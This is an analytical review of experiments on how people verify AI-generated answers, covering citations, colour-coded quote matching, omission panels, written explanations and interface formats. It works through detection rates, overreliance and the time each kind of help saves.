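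The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences at most. Some people saw no citations, some one and some five. For valid citations, the researchers searched the web with the finished answer and cited the top results, so the model had not used even these pages to write the answer. Other people saw random citations, taken from other people's questions.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Random citations also raised trust, though less than valid ones, and five citations raised it no more than one. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and "checked" means only that they held the mouse over the number to see the web address. The experiment recorded no visits to the cited pages, so it can't show what people think once they have read a source.

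People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. The address may have put them off, or people may check more often when they already have doubts. The researchers assigned the citations at random, but people chose whether to check them, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation (7.73). Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust mainly among people who didn't check them.

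A pointer could instead tell people where to look. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, a study led from the University of the Arts London, built a tool that colours quotes according to how well they match the source. A model answers questions about 162 documents on climate storytelling and includes quotes that are supposed to be word for word. A separate program then looks for each quote in the document:

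- If the words match exactly, the score is 1.
- If they largely overlap but the model has changed or dropped some, the score is between 0.4 and 1.
- If only scattered keywords match, the score is below 0.4.

The tool underlines quotes in green at 0.8 or above, in yellow from 0.4 up to 0.8, and in red below 0.4. Clicking a quote opens the document at that place.

Twenty-six professionals, including filmmakers, journalists and game designers, developed story ideas for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes with a plainer version. Both versions had numbered citations that opened the source, but only the tool had coloured, clickable quotes. People hovered over citations and quotes about 21 times each with the colours, compared with 3.5 times without. However, 95% of the hovers with the colours were on underlines, which the plainer version didn't have, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean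 people checked more. Hovers on the numbered citations fell to about one per person. People opened source documents slightly more often with the colours (2.6 times against 1.8), but the difference could be chance, and they rated checking as no easier. Four said lack of time kept them from checking further.

The colours directed attention to the doubtful quotes. Quotes with a poor match drew 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for those with a good match. The warnings were also usually right. Xu and colleagues later checked all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 were wrong. The model had made up 37, misattributed 36 and paraphrased 6. A text search takes almost no computing power, and here it checked 1,340 quotes, which would have taken a person a long time.

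Trust in the AI rose from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The study did not measure whether participants caught more errors, so we don't know whether the added trust was good for them. About 94% of the quotes were green, so most of what participants saw was reassuring.

### What a pointer cannot show

Citations, quotes and highlights link statements in the answer to the source document. If the document lists three threats to the capercaillie and the answer names only two, they cannot lead the reader to the third.

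*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that also works from the source. Before anyone asks a question, a model lists the claims in each scientific paper, paragraph by paragraph, and a program finds sentences with similar wording to serve as evidence. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims. The system then matches these with the relevant claims from the papers. A side panel shows the claims that the answer includes on teal cards and those it omits on red cards, with a bar for the share covered. Each new question took about 90 seconds to process.

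The study compared PaperTrail with an ordinary interface, in which clicking on a sentence showed the passage behind it. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each edited two AI-written texts, one with each interface. The texts were about 300 words long and covered four papers about Mars exploration. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the model from 4.2 to 3.7 out of seven, whereas the coloured quotes had raised trust. PaperTrail has a panel that lists what an answer leaves out, which gives people more reason to doubt the answer than green underlines do.

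Their doubts did not visibly change how much they edited. On a scale where 1 means the AI's text was left unchanged, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without. The score is based on changed words, so it doesn't distinguish corrected errors from changes of style. People also found PaperTrail less usable. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a complicated interface in limited time left people with less attention for editing, and argue that lower trust alone will not change behaviour while people are short of time. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, so sources do change decisions in some settings.

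A list of omissions can only include claims that the method found in the source. PaperTrail's method recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in 50 biomedical abstracts, and 62% of the model-written claims in a second set. An empty red list would therefore be weak evidence that an answer had left nothing out. A long list is also a problem, because most summaries should omit most of what a paper says, and somebody still has to decide which omissions matter.

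A pointer can also lead to an exact quote that has been taken out of context. Suppose a model quoted "53%" from the grouse article, the share of nests raided before the feeding, but presented it as the share *after* feeding. A matching program would underline the quote in green because it matches the source exactly, and the link would lead to the right sentence. A person would notice the mistake only by reading that sentence and comparing it with the claim.

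The last difficulty is an answer that draws on many passages. Alt and colleagues score a ranking as

score = 1 ÷ (*r* − *m* + 1)

where *r* is the number of sentences a reader has to go through before they have enough, and *m* is the smallest number that could have been enough. A perfect ranking scores 1. If the two sentences about *Telos* come first and third on the list, *r* is 3 and *m* is 2, so the score is 0.5. With GPT-4o doing the ranking, the average was 0.94 for claims that needed one sentence, 0.73 for those that needed two and 0.51 for those that needed three or more. A newer reasoning model, o3, did better than GPT-4o on half of the claims (0.88 against 0.83 overall), so part of the problem may shrink as models improve. Still, every method in the main comparison sometimes made the reader go through ten sentences or more, although no claim needed more than six.

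These claims were short, and each could be settled by reading a known set of sentences. But to confirm that an article "reports no harm to other birds", the checker has to read the whole article. If the statement is false, a pointer can lead the checker to a sentence that disproves it.

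## Do written explanations make checking faster, and what do checkers miss?

Written explanations should save more time than pointers because they compare the output with the source as well as locate the relevant passage. In the most detailed experiment on the question, they did save more time, but the people who read explanations missed more than twice as many errors as the people who read the source.

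In that experiment, Irons and colleagues at CSIRO had people tick or cross the cells of a table. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. The cells came from three articles on The Conversation, where academics write for general readers. The articles were about the capercaillie, a rare possum and an endangered Australian bird. GPT-OSS:20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, filled in five cells per article, and each person judged all 15.

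The model's original answers were all accurate, so the researchers had to create wrong ones. They repeated the request but told the model to give plausible but incorrect answers, then edited these to match the correct answers in format and level of detail. On average, 30% of the cells a person saw were wrong.

Each person was in one of three groups of 54, chosen at random:

- **Whole article.** They could scroll through the PDF and search it.
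- **Retrieved passages.** They saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer and the name of its field.
- **Written explanation.** They saw a short text by the same model on why the answer fitted the article.

Only the people in the whole-article group could open the article.

| | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
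| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own verdict (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI behind the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Passages cut the time per answer by 28% and explanations by 45%, and all three groups differed reliably in speed. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Both kinds of help made the work feel easier. Judged on time, accuracy and effort alone, the explanation looks like the best of the three.

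The acceptance rates suggest the opposite. The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, but only 70% were right. Even if the group accepted every right answer, the remaining 16.5% of answers it accepted were wrong. That is 55% of all the wrong answers, so the group caught at most 45% of them.

### Working out the detection rates

Accuracy and acceptance together give the exact figure. Both contain the same term for right answers that people accept, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

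accuracy − acceptance rate = *e*(2*d* − 1)

Here *e* is again the error rate and *d* the detection rate. Solving for *d* gives

*d* = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance rate) ÷ 2*e*

For the explanation group, that is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%. Adding the two equations instead of subtracting them gives the share of right answers that people accepted. The next table applies both results to 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. All of its figures are calculated from the published averages.

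| Out of 100 answers | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 64 | 59 | 69 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, rejected | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong, accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False trust | 11% | 9% | 21% |

Per 100 answers, the explanation group missed ten more errors than the whole-article group but made five fewer false rejections. Its accuracy was therefore only five percentage points lower, which understates the difference in missed errors. About a fifth of the cells the explanation group approved were wrong, compared with a ninth for the whole-article group.

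The derivation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. A small departure would hardly matter, since at 27% the explanation group's detection rate would be 39%. Irons and colleagues also charted and tested accuracy on the wrong answers alone, which is the detection rate. It was far lower with explanations than with the article or the passages, by 1.18 and 1.78 standard deviations. The derived gaps of about 33 and 40 percentage points fit these effect sizes if individual scores had a standard deviation of 23 to 28 points, which is plausible when each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

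Did the explanations make people worse judges, or just readier to accept? In signal detection theory, the usual measure of ability is

sensitivity = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

where *f* is the share of right answers that people reject and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. From the derived rates, sensitivity comes to about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. On this reckoning ability barely differed, and nearly all of the gap in detection came from a greater readiness to accept. The figure for explanations is shaky, though, because it depends on the 2% or so of right answers that the group rejected, and a slightly different percentage would move it a good deal.

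The explanation group missed the most errors but felt just as sure of their verdicts as everyone else. All three groups trusted the help they were given about equally, rating the explanations, passages or article between 5.5 and 5.7 out of seven. But the explanation group had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table. Across all participants, those who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers, while trust in the help had almost no connection with acceptance. People answered these questions at the end, so trust may have led to acceptance or the other way round. Irons and colleagues suggest that someone who has just ticked nearly every cell may conclude that the AI is good.

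By comparison, people who read the passages caught at least as many errors as people with the whole article, and in less time. But they also wrongly rejected more right answers, about 16% compared with 9%. The search program used the answer as its query, which may explain both results. A wrong answer, such as "Alberta, Canada" for an article about Scotland, tends to bring up paragraphs that don't support it, because nothing in the article does. When a right answer draws on more than three paragraphs, some of its support will be missing too, so a careful reader may reject it.

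### Short answers and answers that combine passages

Irons and colleagues then split the cells into two types. The location and technology are simple answers, each a single fact. The threats, main finding and recommended actions are lists or summaries that draw on several parts of the article.

For simple answers, the kind of help people had made no reliable difference to their accuracy. For longer answers, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. The groups differed much more in how many of the longer answers they accepted. People with explanations accepted by far the most, and people with passages accepted the fewest.

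Perhaps people accept an answer with an explanation when checking it properly would be hard work, and reject an answer when three paragraphs don't settle whether it is correct. Irons and colleagues offer both ideas as speculation and describe the split between simple and longer answers as exploratory. Each person judged only six simple answers and nine longer ones. The pattern is still a concern because the explanations did the most harm on long answers, where checkers most want help.

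### A model told to justify the answer

The biggest reservation concerns how the researchers obtained the explanations. They asked the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right. For some of the wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was incorrect instead, and the researchers left those explanations in. The same model wrote the answers and the explanations, and nobody had asked it to check anything. But the instructions told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, so they had good reason to mistake a defence of the answer for an independent check.

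This makes the 40% hard to interpret. If people simply followed the explanation's conclusion, their detection rate would equal the share of wrong answers that the model had flagged, which Irons and colleagues don't report. Explanations from a model that had honestly looked for errors would probably have improved detection, by an amount that depends on how many errors it found.

Other features of the design could push the results in either direction:

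- **Timing.** The averages include only correct verdicts. By the same arithmetic as before, about 85% of the explanation group's correct verdicts were ticks on right answers, compared with about 74% for the whole-article group. If it takes less time to confirm a right answer than to reject a wrong one, part of the difference in speed comes from this mix.
- **Screening.** The researchers left out articles for which a participant had barely opened the help or had finished in under 30 seconds. The results therefore describe people who did look. At work many people may not, just as Ding and colleagues' participants rarely checked citations.
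- **Planted errors.** A model wrote the wrong answers on request. Some were wrong from start to finish, such as a list of threats with no true item in it. A real error is more often one wrong number in an otherwise good sentence, and every group might miss more of those.
- **Participants.** These were members of the public with nothing at stake in the table. Someone who curates data for a living might read an explanation more sceptically, or might be in more of a hurry.

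A checker at work can usually open the source as well as read the explanation, and the CSIRO experiment gave nobody both.

### Claims written to fool people

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) reports an earlier experiment that fills two of these gaps by asking the model a neutral question and giving one group both the explanation and the passages.

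The researchers used claims from FoolMeTwice, a collection of true and false statements that people wrote from Wikipedia to try to fool others. One true claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. They picked 200 claims, half of them true, that each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, split them into five groups of 16 and gave each person 20 claims. They set no time limit and discouraged people from searching the web.

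For each claim, a search program picked ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model of that time, received the claim and these paragraphs and wrote a short paragraph on whether the evidence showed the claim to be true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the Wikipedia paragraphs.

The task differs from checking a table because people wrote the claims. The AI output that participants could accept or reject was the verdict in the explanation.

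| What people saw | Time per claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | not given | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 2.5 min | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Written explanation | 1.0 min | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 2.7 min | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | not given | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

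(The rows for groups that saw no AI verdict use the same division of claims, for comparison. The two figures marked "about" are arithmetic: the last two columns weighted 78 to 22.)

The explanation cut the time by 60% compared with passages, with no loss of accuracy overall. In the CSIRO experiment it saved only 23%, probably because the passages it replaced were much shorter. They were three paragraphs from a short news article, whereas this study used ten paragraphs averaging 188 words, or almost 1,900 words in total. People can't have read all ten carefully in two and a half minutes, and the screen showed only the top paragraph in full until they clicked on the others.

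When the explanation was wrong, people reached the right verdict only 35% of the time, which is below chance and below the 49% reached by people who saw only the claim. Across all claims, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, slightly less than the 78% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's verdict. They rejected some of its correct verdicts and accepted most of its wrong ones.

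The 35% comes from only about 70 judgements, by 16 people who each saw four or five wrong explanations, and individual scores varied widely. But it is close to the 40% from CSIRO, which used different material and a different model, and did not ask the model to defend anything. So the instruction to justify the answer can't be the whole reason people miss errors that an explanation supports.

Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the wrong ones evidently didn't give them pause. (Whether people save time by skipping the reading is a separate question.)

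When people caught a wrong explanation, the most common clue was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). One true claim, in deliberately odd wording, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. In the explanation, this was labeled false, but his place of death was given as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave as in the Bronx. One participant said the explanation sounded as if it agreed with the claim. Newer models should produce such plain contradictions less often, which would remove the clue people relied on most.

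People also overruled correct explanations, most often because of something they remembered or guessed. One person accepted a false claim about Alcatraz because they had toured the prison and thought they remembered hearing about a music room where inmates could play as a reward.

### Adding the passages, or the opposite case

One group saw both the source passages and an explanation that cited them. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the passages alone, so the time saving was gone. Their overall accuracy was as high as any other group's. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people with the explanation alone and 54% for people with the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, either difference could be chance. There is no sign in these figures that seeing the passages stopped wrong explanations from misleading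 people.

Most people in this group said they had based their decisions on the passages, and those who overruled a wrong explanation usually cited something they had read there. That is hard to reconcile with the 43% figure, unless the explanation influenced how they read the passages. The experiment can't show whether it did, but the result does mean that access to the source, which the CSIRO participants lacked, doesn't guarantee that people will reject a wrong explanation.

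The last group saw a two-sided explanation, which Si and colleagues call contrastive. They asked the model twice about each claim, once to explain why it was true and once why it was false, and showed the two texts side by side with no overall verdict. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Because the ordinary explanation was right far more often than it was wrong, the losses in accuracy outweighed the gains, and the two-sided group did no better overall than the group with plain passages.

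Sometimes the weaker argument was easy to spot. In the case against the Neptune claim, the model argued that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that a total of 14 moons contradicted the claim of more than 13. In about a quarter of decisions, people noticed that both texts in effect supported the same answer, and chose it. But a model can also argue well for something false. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. In the case against it, the model correctly wrote that he ranked fifth. In the case in favour, it just repeated that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia. Readers without the passages could only compare the two texts, and some chose wrongly. The most common way to decide, at 42%, was to judge which side sounded more convincing.

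In about a fifth of cases, the ten paragraphs found by the search lacked some of the evidence needed. The AI's verdict was right 68% of the time in those cases, compared with 80% when the evidence was complete, and people also did worse, whichever kind of help they had. An explanation written from incomplete passages lacks the same evidence, but the reader can't see what is missing.

The two experiments suggest that how much explanations help depends heavily on how often they spot the error. In Si and colleagues' study, people reached the right verdict 87% of the time when the explanation was right and 35% when it was wrong. At those rates, if a model spotted 78% of the wrong answers in a table, people would reject about 76% of them (0.78 × 87% + 0.22 × 35%). That would match the detection rate of CSIRO's whole-article readers, in perhaps half the time. If the model defended every wrong answer,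 people would reject 35%. This is a rough calculation that mixes two different tasks, and 78% may be too optimistic when the same model wrote the answer, since it may make the same mistake again. Even so, a result for explanations in general is of little use unless we know how good the explanations were.

### Journalists and the general public

Both experiments tested ordinary members of the public. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) also included journalists. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) evidently reports the same experiment, because many of the test statistics are identical. The 2025 paper reports a sample of 406 people including journalists, while the 2024 paper reports 406 laypeople and 27 journalists, and its group sizes add up to those numbers.

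Participants judged whether eight news items on crime, the environment and gender were true or fake. After judging each item, they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system and judged it again. The researchers had set the ratings themselves and deliberately made two of them wrong, rating one true item as fake and one fake item as true. One group saw only the rating. Another also saw highlights of important claims and emotional language, and a score for how hard the text was to read. The remaining group saw a written explanation that people had prepared using fact-checking websites. It represented what a very good system might write one day, so the study tested well-written explanations rather than typical ones.

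| | Accuracy before seeing the AI's rating | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI rating alone | 75% | |

The professionals started out well ahead of the AI and gained almost nothing from it. They also followed the two wrong ratings much less often than laypeople did. Laypeople improved by nine points and ended up ahead of the AI, unlike the explanation readers in Si and colleagues' experiment. The nine points cover all three groups, including the one that got no explanation, so the explanations can't account for the whole gain.

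It is less clear whether the explanations brought laypeople up to the level of journalists, as the 2024 paper suggests. Laypeople and journalists who saw written explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy, but only ten journalists were in that group, so even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. The difference was also not significant among people who saw just the rating, a group that included eight journalists. Everything known about journalists and wrong ratings comes from 27 people judging two items each, and the researchers had picked clearly true or clearly fake items so that the mistakes would be easy to spot. In Si and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the claims came from people trying to fool the reader.

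Journalists trusted the system less than laypeople did when both groups saw only its rating, or the rating with highlights, but the difference was not significant when they saw written explanations. Trust ratings given at the end of the experiment were higher with highlights or explanations, for both journalists and laypeople.

The 2025 paper concludes, more cautiously, that explanations made the system seem more useful and easier to understand but did not consistently improve people's decisions. Median accuracy was higher with written explanations, but results varied more from person to person. The paper reports no checking times, so it can't show whether journalists read explanations faster than sources.

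Of the participants who saw only the rating, 20% asked for more detail on how the AI had arrived at it, about twice the share in the other groups. But when the researchers asked what else would help participants judge an article, the most common request was for information about its source, including a link to the original.

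## When do explanations slow checking down?

The written explanations in the CSIRO experiment saved time partly because the people who read them did not have the article to read. Most people who check AI output at work also have the document, and if they read both, the explanation adds to their reading.

### Adding up the reading time

Suppose that reading the source and reaching a verdict takes *s* seconds per answer, and reading the explanation takes *e* seconds. The checker reads every explanation but still opens the source for a share *q* of the answers. The average time per answer is then

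time = *e* + *q* × *s*

Without explanations, the checker reads the source every time and needs *s* seconds. So explanations save time only if

*q* < 1 − *e* ÷ *s*

If *s* is 46 seconds, about what CSIRO's whole-article readers needed, and *e* is 15 seconds, an invented figure, the limit is 1 − 15 ÷ 46, or about 0.67.

| Share of answers for which the checker opens the source | Time per answer | Compared with reading only the source |
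|---|---|---|
| None | 15 s | 31 s saved |
| 50% | 38 s | 8 s saved |
| 67% | 46 s | no difference |
| 90% | 56 s | 10 s lost |
| All | 61 s | 15 s lost |

Explanations save time only on answers for which the checker doesn't open the source, so the checker who saves the most time relies on the explanation alone. A careful checker who reads both the explanation and the source every time spends 15 seconds more per answer.

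This changes if the explanation also shortens the search, for example by quoting the decisive sentence. If checking the source then takes only *s*′ seconds, the limit becomes (*s* − *e*) ÷ *s*′. With *s*′ = 25, someone who opens the source every time needs 40 seconds, six fewer than without the explanation. For someone who always opens the source, an explanation saves time only if it shortens the source check by more than the time it takes to read. In Si and colleagues' experiment it apparently didn't, since people given both passages and an explanation took slightly longer than people given passages alone.

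The formula also assumes that the checker opens the source for average answers. People probably open it for the difficult ones, which take longer, so the true limit is likely lower.

Explanations can slow people down when they don't replace any reading, as an experiment at the University of Bremen shows. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict from a table of grades, debts and family background whether a student would graduate or drop out. Participants then saw an AI's suggestion, in some cases with an explanation of which facts had counted most, and decided again. Compared with the suggestion alone, the second decision took 1.9 times as long with coloured highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. The researchers tested the charts and texts in a later round with a different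 AI, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

Even so, people spent less than five seconds on 45% of the explanations. The researchers had hidden an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had just agreed with their correct answer, so they had little reason to read further. In general, people took about half as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with them. The time people spend on an explanation therefore depends on whether they already have an opinion, and a checker who hasn't yet read the source often won't have one.

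Extra information slows only some people down. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), twelve people chose between model responses, both with and without a display of quality measures. The median time was 80 seconds with the display and 63 without, but only six of the twelve were slower with it.

### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recorded how often 208 people recruited through Prolific opened the source when they also had an explanation. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Clicking either of two boxes below the verdict revealed one of the texts on which the AI had based it. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

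One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false, with 31% certainty. The first group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. The second group saw a verdict explanation, which was that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation and that, according to the original, a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The third group saw an uncertainty explanation, which listed phrases in the evidence that agreed or conflicted with the claim and how each had affected the AI's certainty.

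| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Right AI verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong AI verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |

With an explanation, fewer people opened every text, so the explanations replaced some reading. But almost everyone still opened at least one of the two texts for each claim. That puts *q* close to 1 in the time account, so the explanations could only have saved time by reducing how much of the evidence people read. Suppose each text takes a minute to read and the explanation takes 30 seconds. Someone who reads the explanation then has to skip one text on half of the claims to make up that time.

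Warren and colleagues do not report decision times, so we cannot tell from their study whether explanations slowed checking down. They report only the average session length of 29 minutes and 54 seconds, which covers all three groups and includes the instructions and the questionnaire.

The explanations had no reliable effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. In every group, people used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts per person, the experiment could have missed a rise in overreliance of about ten points, but it would very likely have detected one as large as the gap at CSIRO.

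In a pilot of an earlier version of the task, people decided whether each claim was true or false, thinking aloud and with no time limit. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often focused on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. They didn't need either, because they could read the evidence for as long as they liked and decide for themselves.

The researchers made two changes to draw attention to the AI. People now chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". They also had a limit of five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanation disappeared and they had to decide. In two further pilot sessions, people paid more attention to the AI. The time limit probably didn't constrain most participants in the main experiment, since eight claims at five minutes each would have taken 40 minutes.

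The behaviour of three people talking to a researcher is weak evidence of how people work alone, but it makes sense. A person who has time loses nothing by skipping the explanation when the evidence is short, open and sufficient.

### Hard to find, easy to check

An explanation is more useful when the answer is slow to work out but quick to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Whether the explanation describes how the model reached the answer matters much less.

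A standard example is a maze. An AI states that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that take very long to find but little time to check.

Checking an explanation can confirm an answer but can't refute it. If the suggested path through a maze runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. The person then has to solve the maze from scratch, having already spent time on the explanation. The same happens with a document when the answer is right but the explanation is wrong. A checker who notices the bad reasoning either rejects a correct answer or still has to do the whole check.

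Fok and Weld give two examples that differ in whether highlighted text is enough to verify an AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted biography saying so, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence. If it judges a film review to be positive and highlights admiring phrases near the beginning, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which in their example ends by calling the film terrible. In the capercaillie table, the study's location is like Einstein's birthplace. The main finding is more like the review, since a later paragraph could qualify it.

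An explanation can help without being complete. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the path through the maze would still help a lot. But if the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, they expect that an explanation would have to draw the shortest path to all three, and that drawing only one would not help. Document checkers face this problem when an answer names the *main* threat to a bird. A quotation about predators shows that predators are a threat, but the checker still needs to know how serious the other threats are.

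As evidence, they list 29 results from earlier experiments and check whether people with AI help did better than both the AI alone and people alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and the combination did better in all five. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanations.

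The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, and some cases are borderline. For example, two of the experiments gave people written arguments for the answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld counted the arguments as allowing verification only in the experiment where people could interact with the AI. In a fairer test, researchers would sort the explanations before anyone knew how people had performed with them.

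### Is the explanation worth the effort?

People don't always verify an answer when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as the result of a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to verify the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. The other two options take effort, and people choose them when the expected benefit is worth it.

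This account predicts that people will often skip the explanation if checking it takes about as much effort as doing the task, and will either accept the answer or work it out themselves. Participants in Warren and colleagues' pilot worked it out themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it drew a path to a wrong exit, the path crossed a wall.

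The first experiment used mazes of three sizes. Drawing the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no reliable difference in the small and medium ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes, and suggest that these weren't difficult enough. That may be right, but their account doesn't specify in advance how difficult a task must be before an explanation helps.

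The second experiment replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to transfer each step to the maze. They accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the drawn path, and about as many as with no explanation. This is probably the most relevant result for documents, because most written explanations also leave the reader to find the matching place in the source, as when an explanation paraphrases an article without quoting it.

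In a third, exploratory experiment, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown three wrong answers, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can easily see is wrong.

In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn path than for written directions. This is useful support for the account because the study measured how much people value an explanation separately from how often they accept wrong answers.

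The experiments mainly measured overreliance, so they don't show how many seconds the explanations saved. Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because the source was always on the screen and every wrong path had a visible fault. A justification for a false figure in a document may not have one.

### Does a better format save reading time?

If written directions are hard to use because of their format, a better layout might reduce *e* without changing the content. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 American undergraduates. Each student saw step-by-step solutions to ten school maths problems and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The students had the problem but no document to consult.

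One group read the solutions as ordinary text. The other three saw the same reasoning in an interactive form, with the problem on the left, the solution on the right, matching colours for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps. One of these three groups saw the reasoning as short blocks of text, another as lines resembling computer code, and the third as a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

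| | Plain text | Text in steps | Code-like lines | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step correctly identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |

People were about 10% faster with the diagram than with plain text, but no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report a significant difference in time across all four groups. However, they print the same test result for correct verdicts, for identifying the wrong step and for time. This looks like a copying error, so their result for time is weak evidence. The new formats probably improved accuracy without slowing people down, and may have saved a few seconds.

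Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked every one as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how well students detect errors and give very little information about how often they reject correct solutions. Students who keep finding errors may also become more suspicious than someone checking a good model's output. This could be one reason colours were associated with better error detection here but worse detection in Nguyen and colleagues' highlighting experiment, where half of the answers were wrong. Having to name the wrong step may also have made students read more closely.

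Fok and Weld point out that interactive explanations often take more time and effort to use, and interfaces that withhold an answer or add warnings can slow people down too. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a structured interface for checking long answers that did save time. People took an average of 159 seconds from choosing how to check a statement to saving a judgement, compared with 211 seconds using a simpler interface. However, eight of the 18 participants commented that the explanations contained too much information or that parts of them overlapped, so shorter explanations might have saved more reading time.

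Involving the user before the model answers can also shorten the reading. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had first answered a model's clarifying questions spent 55 seconds reviewing its response, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They opened an average of 1.1 sources per response, compared with 1.6, but that difference was not reliable. The review time excludes the time people spent answering the questions, so they may not have saved time overall.

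### Why the explanations did not add to overreliance

In the CSIRO study and in Si and colleagues' experiment, people given explanations accepted far more wrong answers than people who read the source. Warren and colleagues found no such increase. Several differences in study design could explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested them separately.

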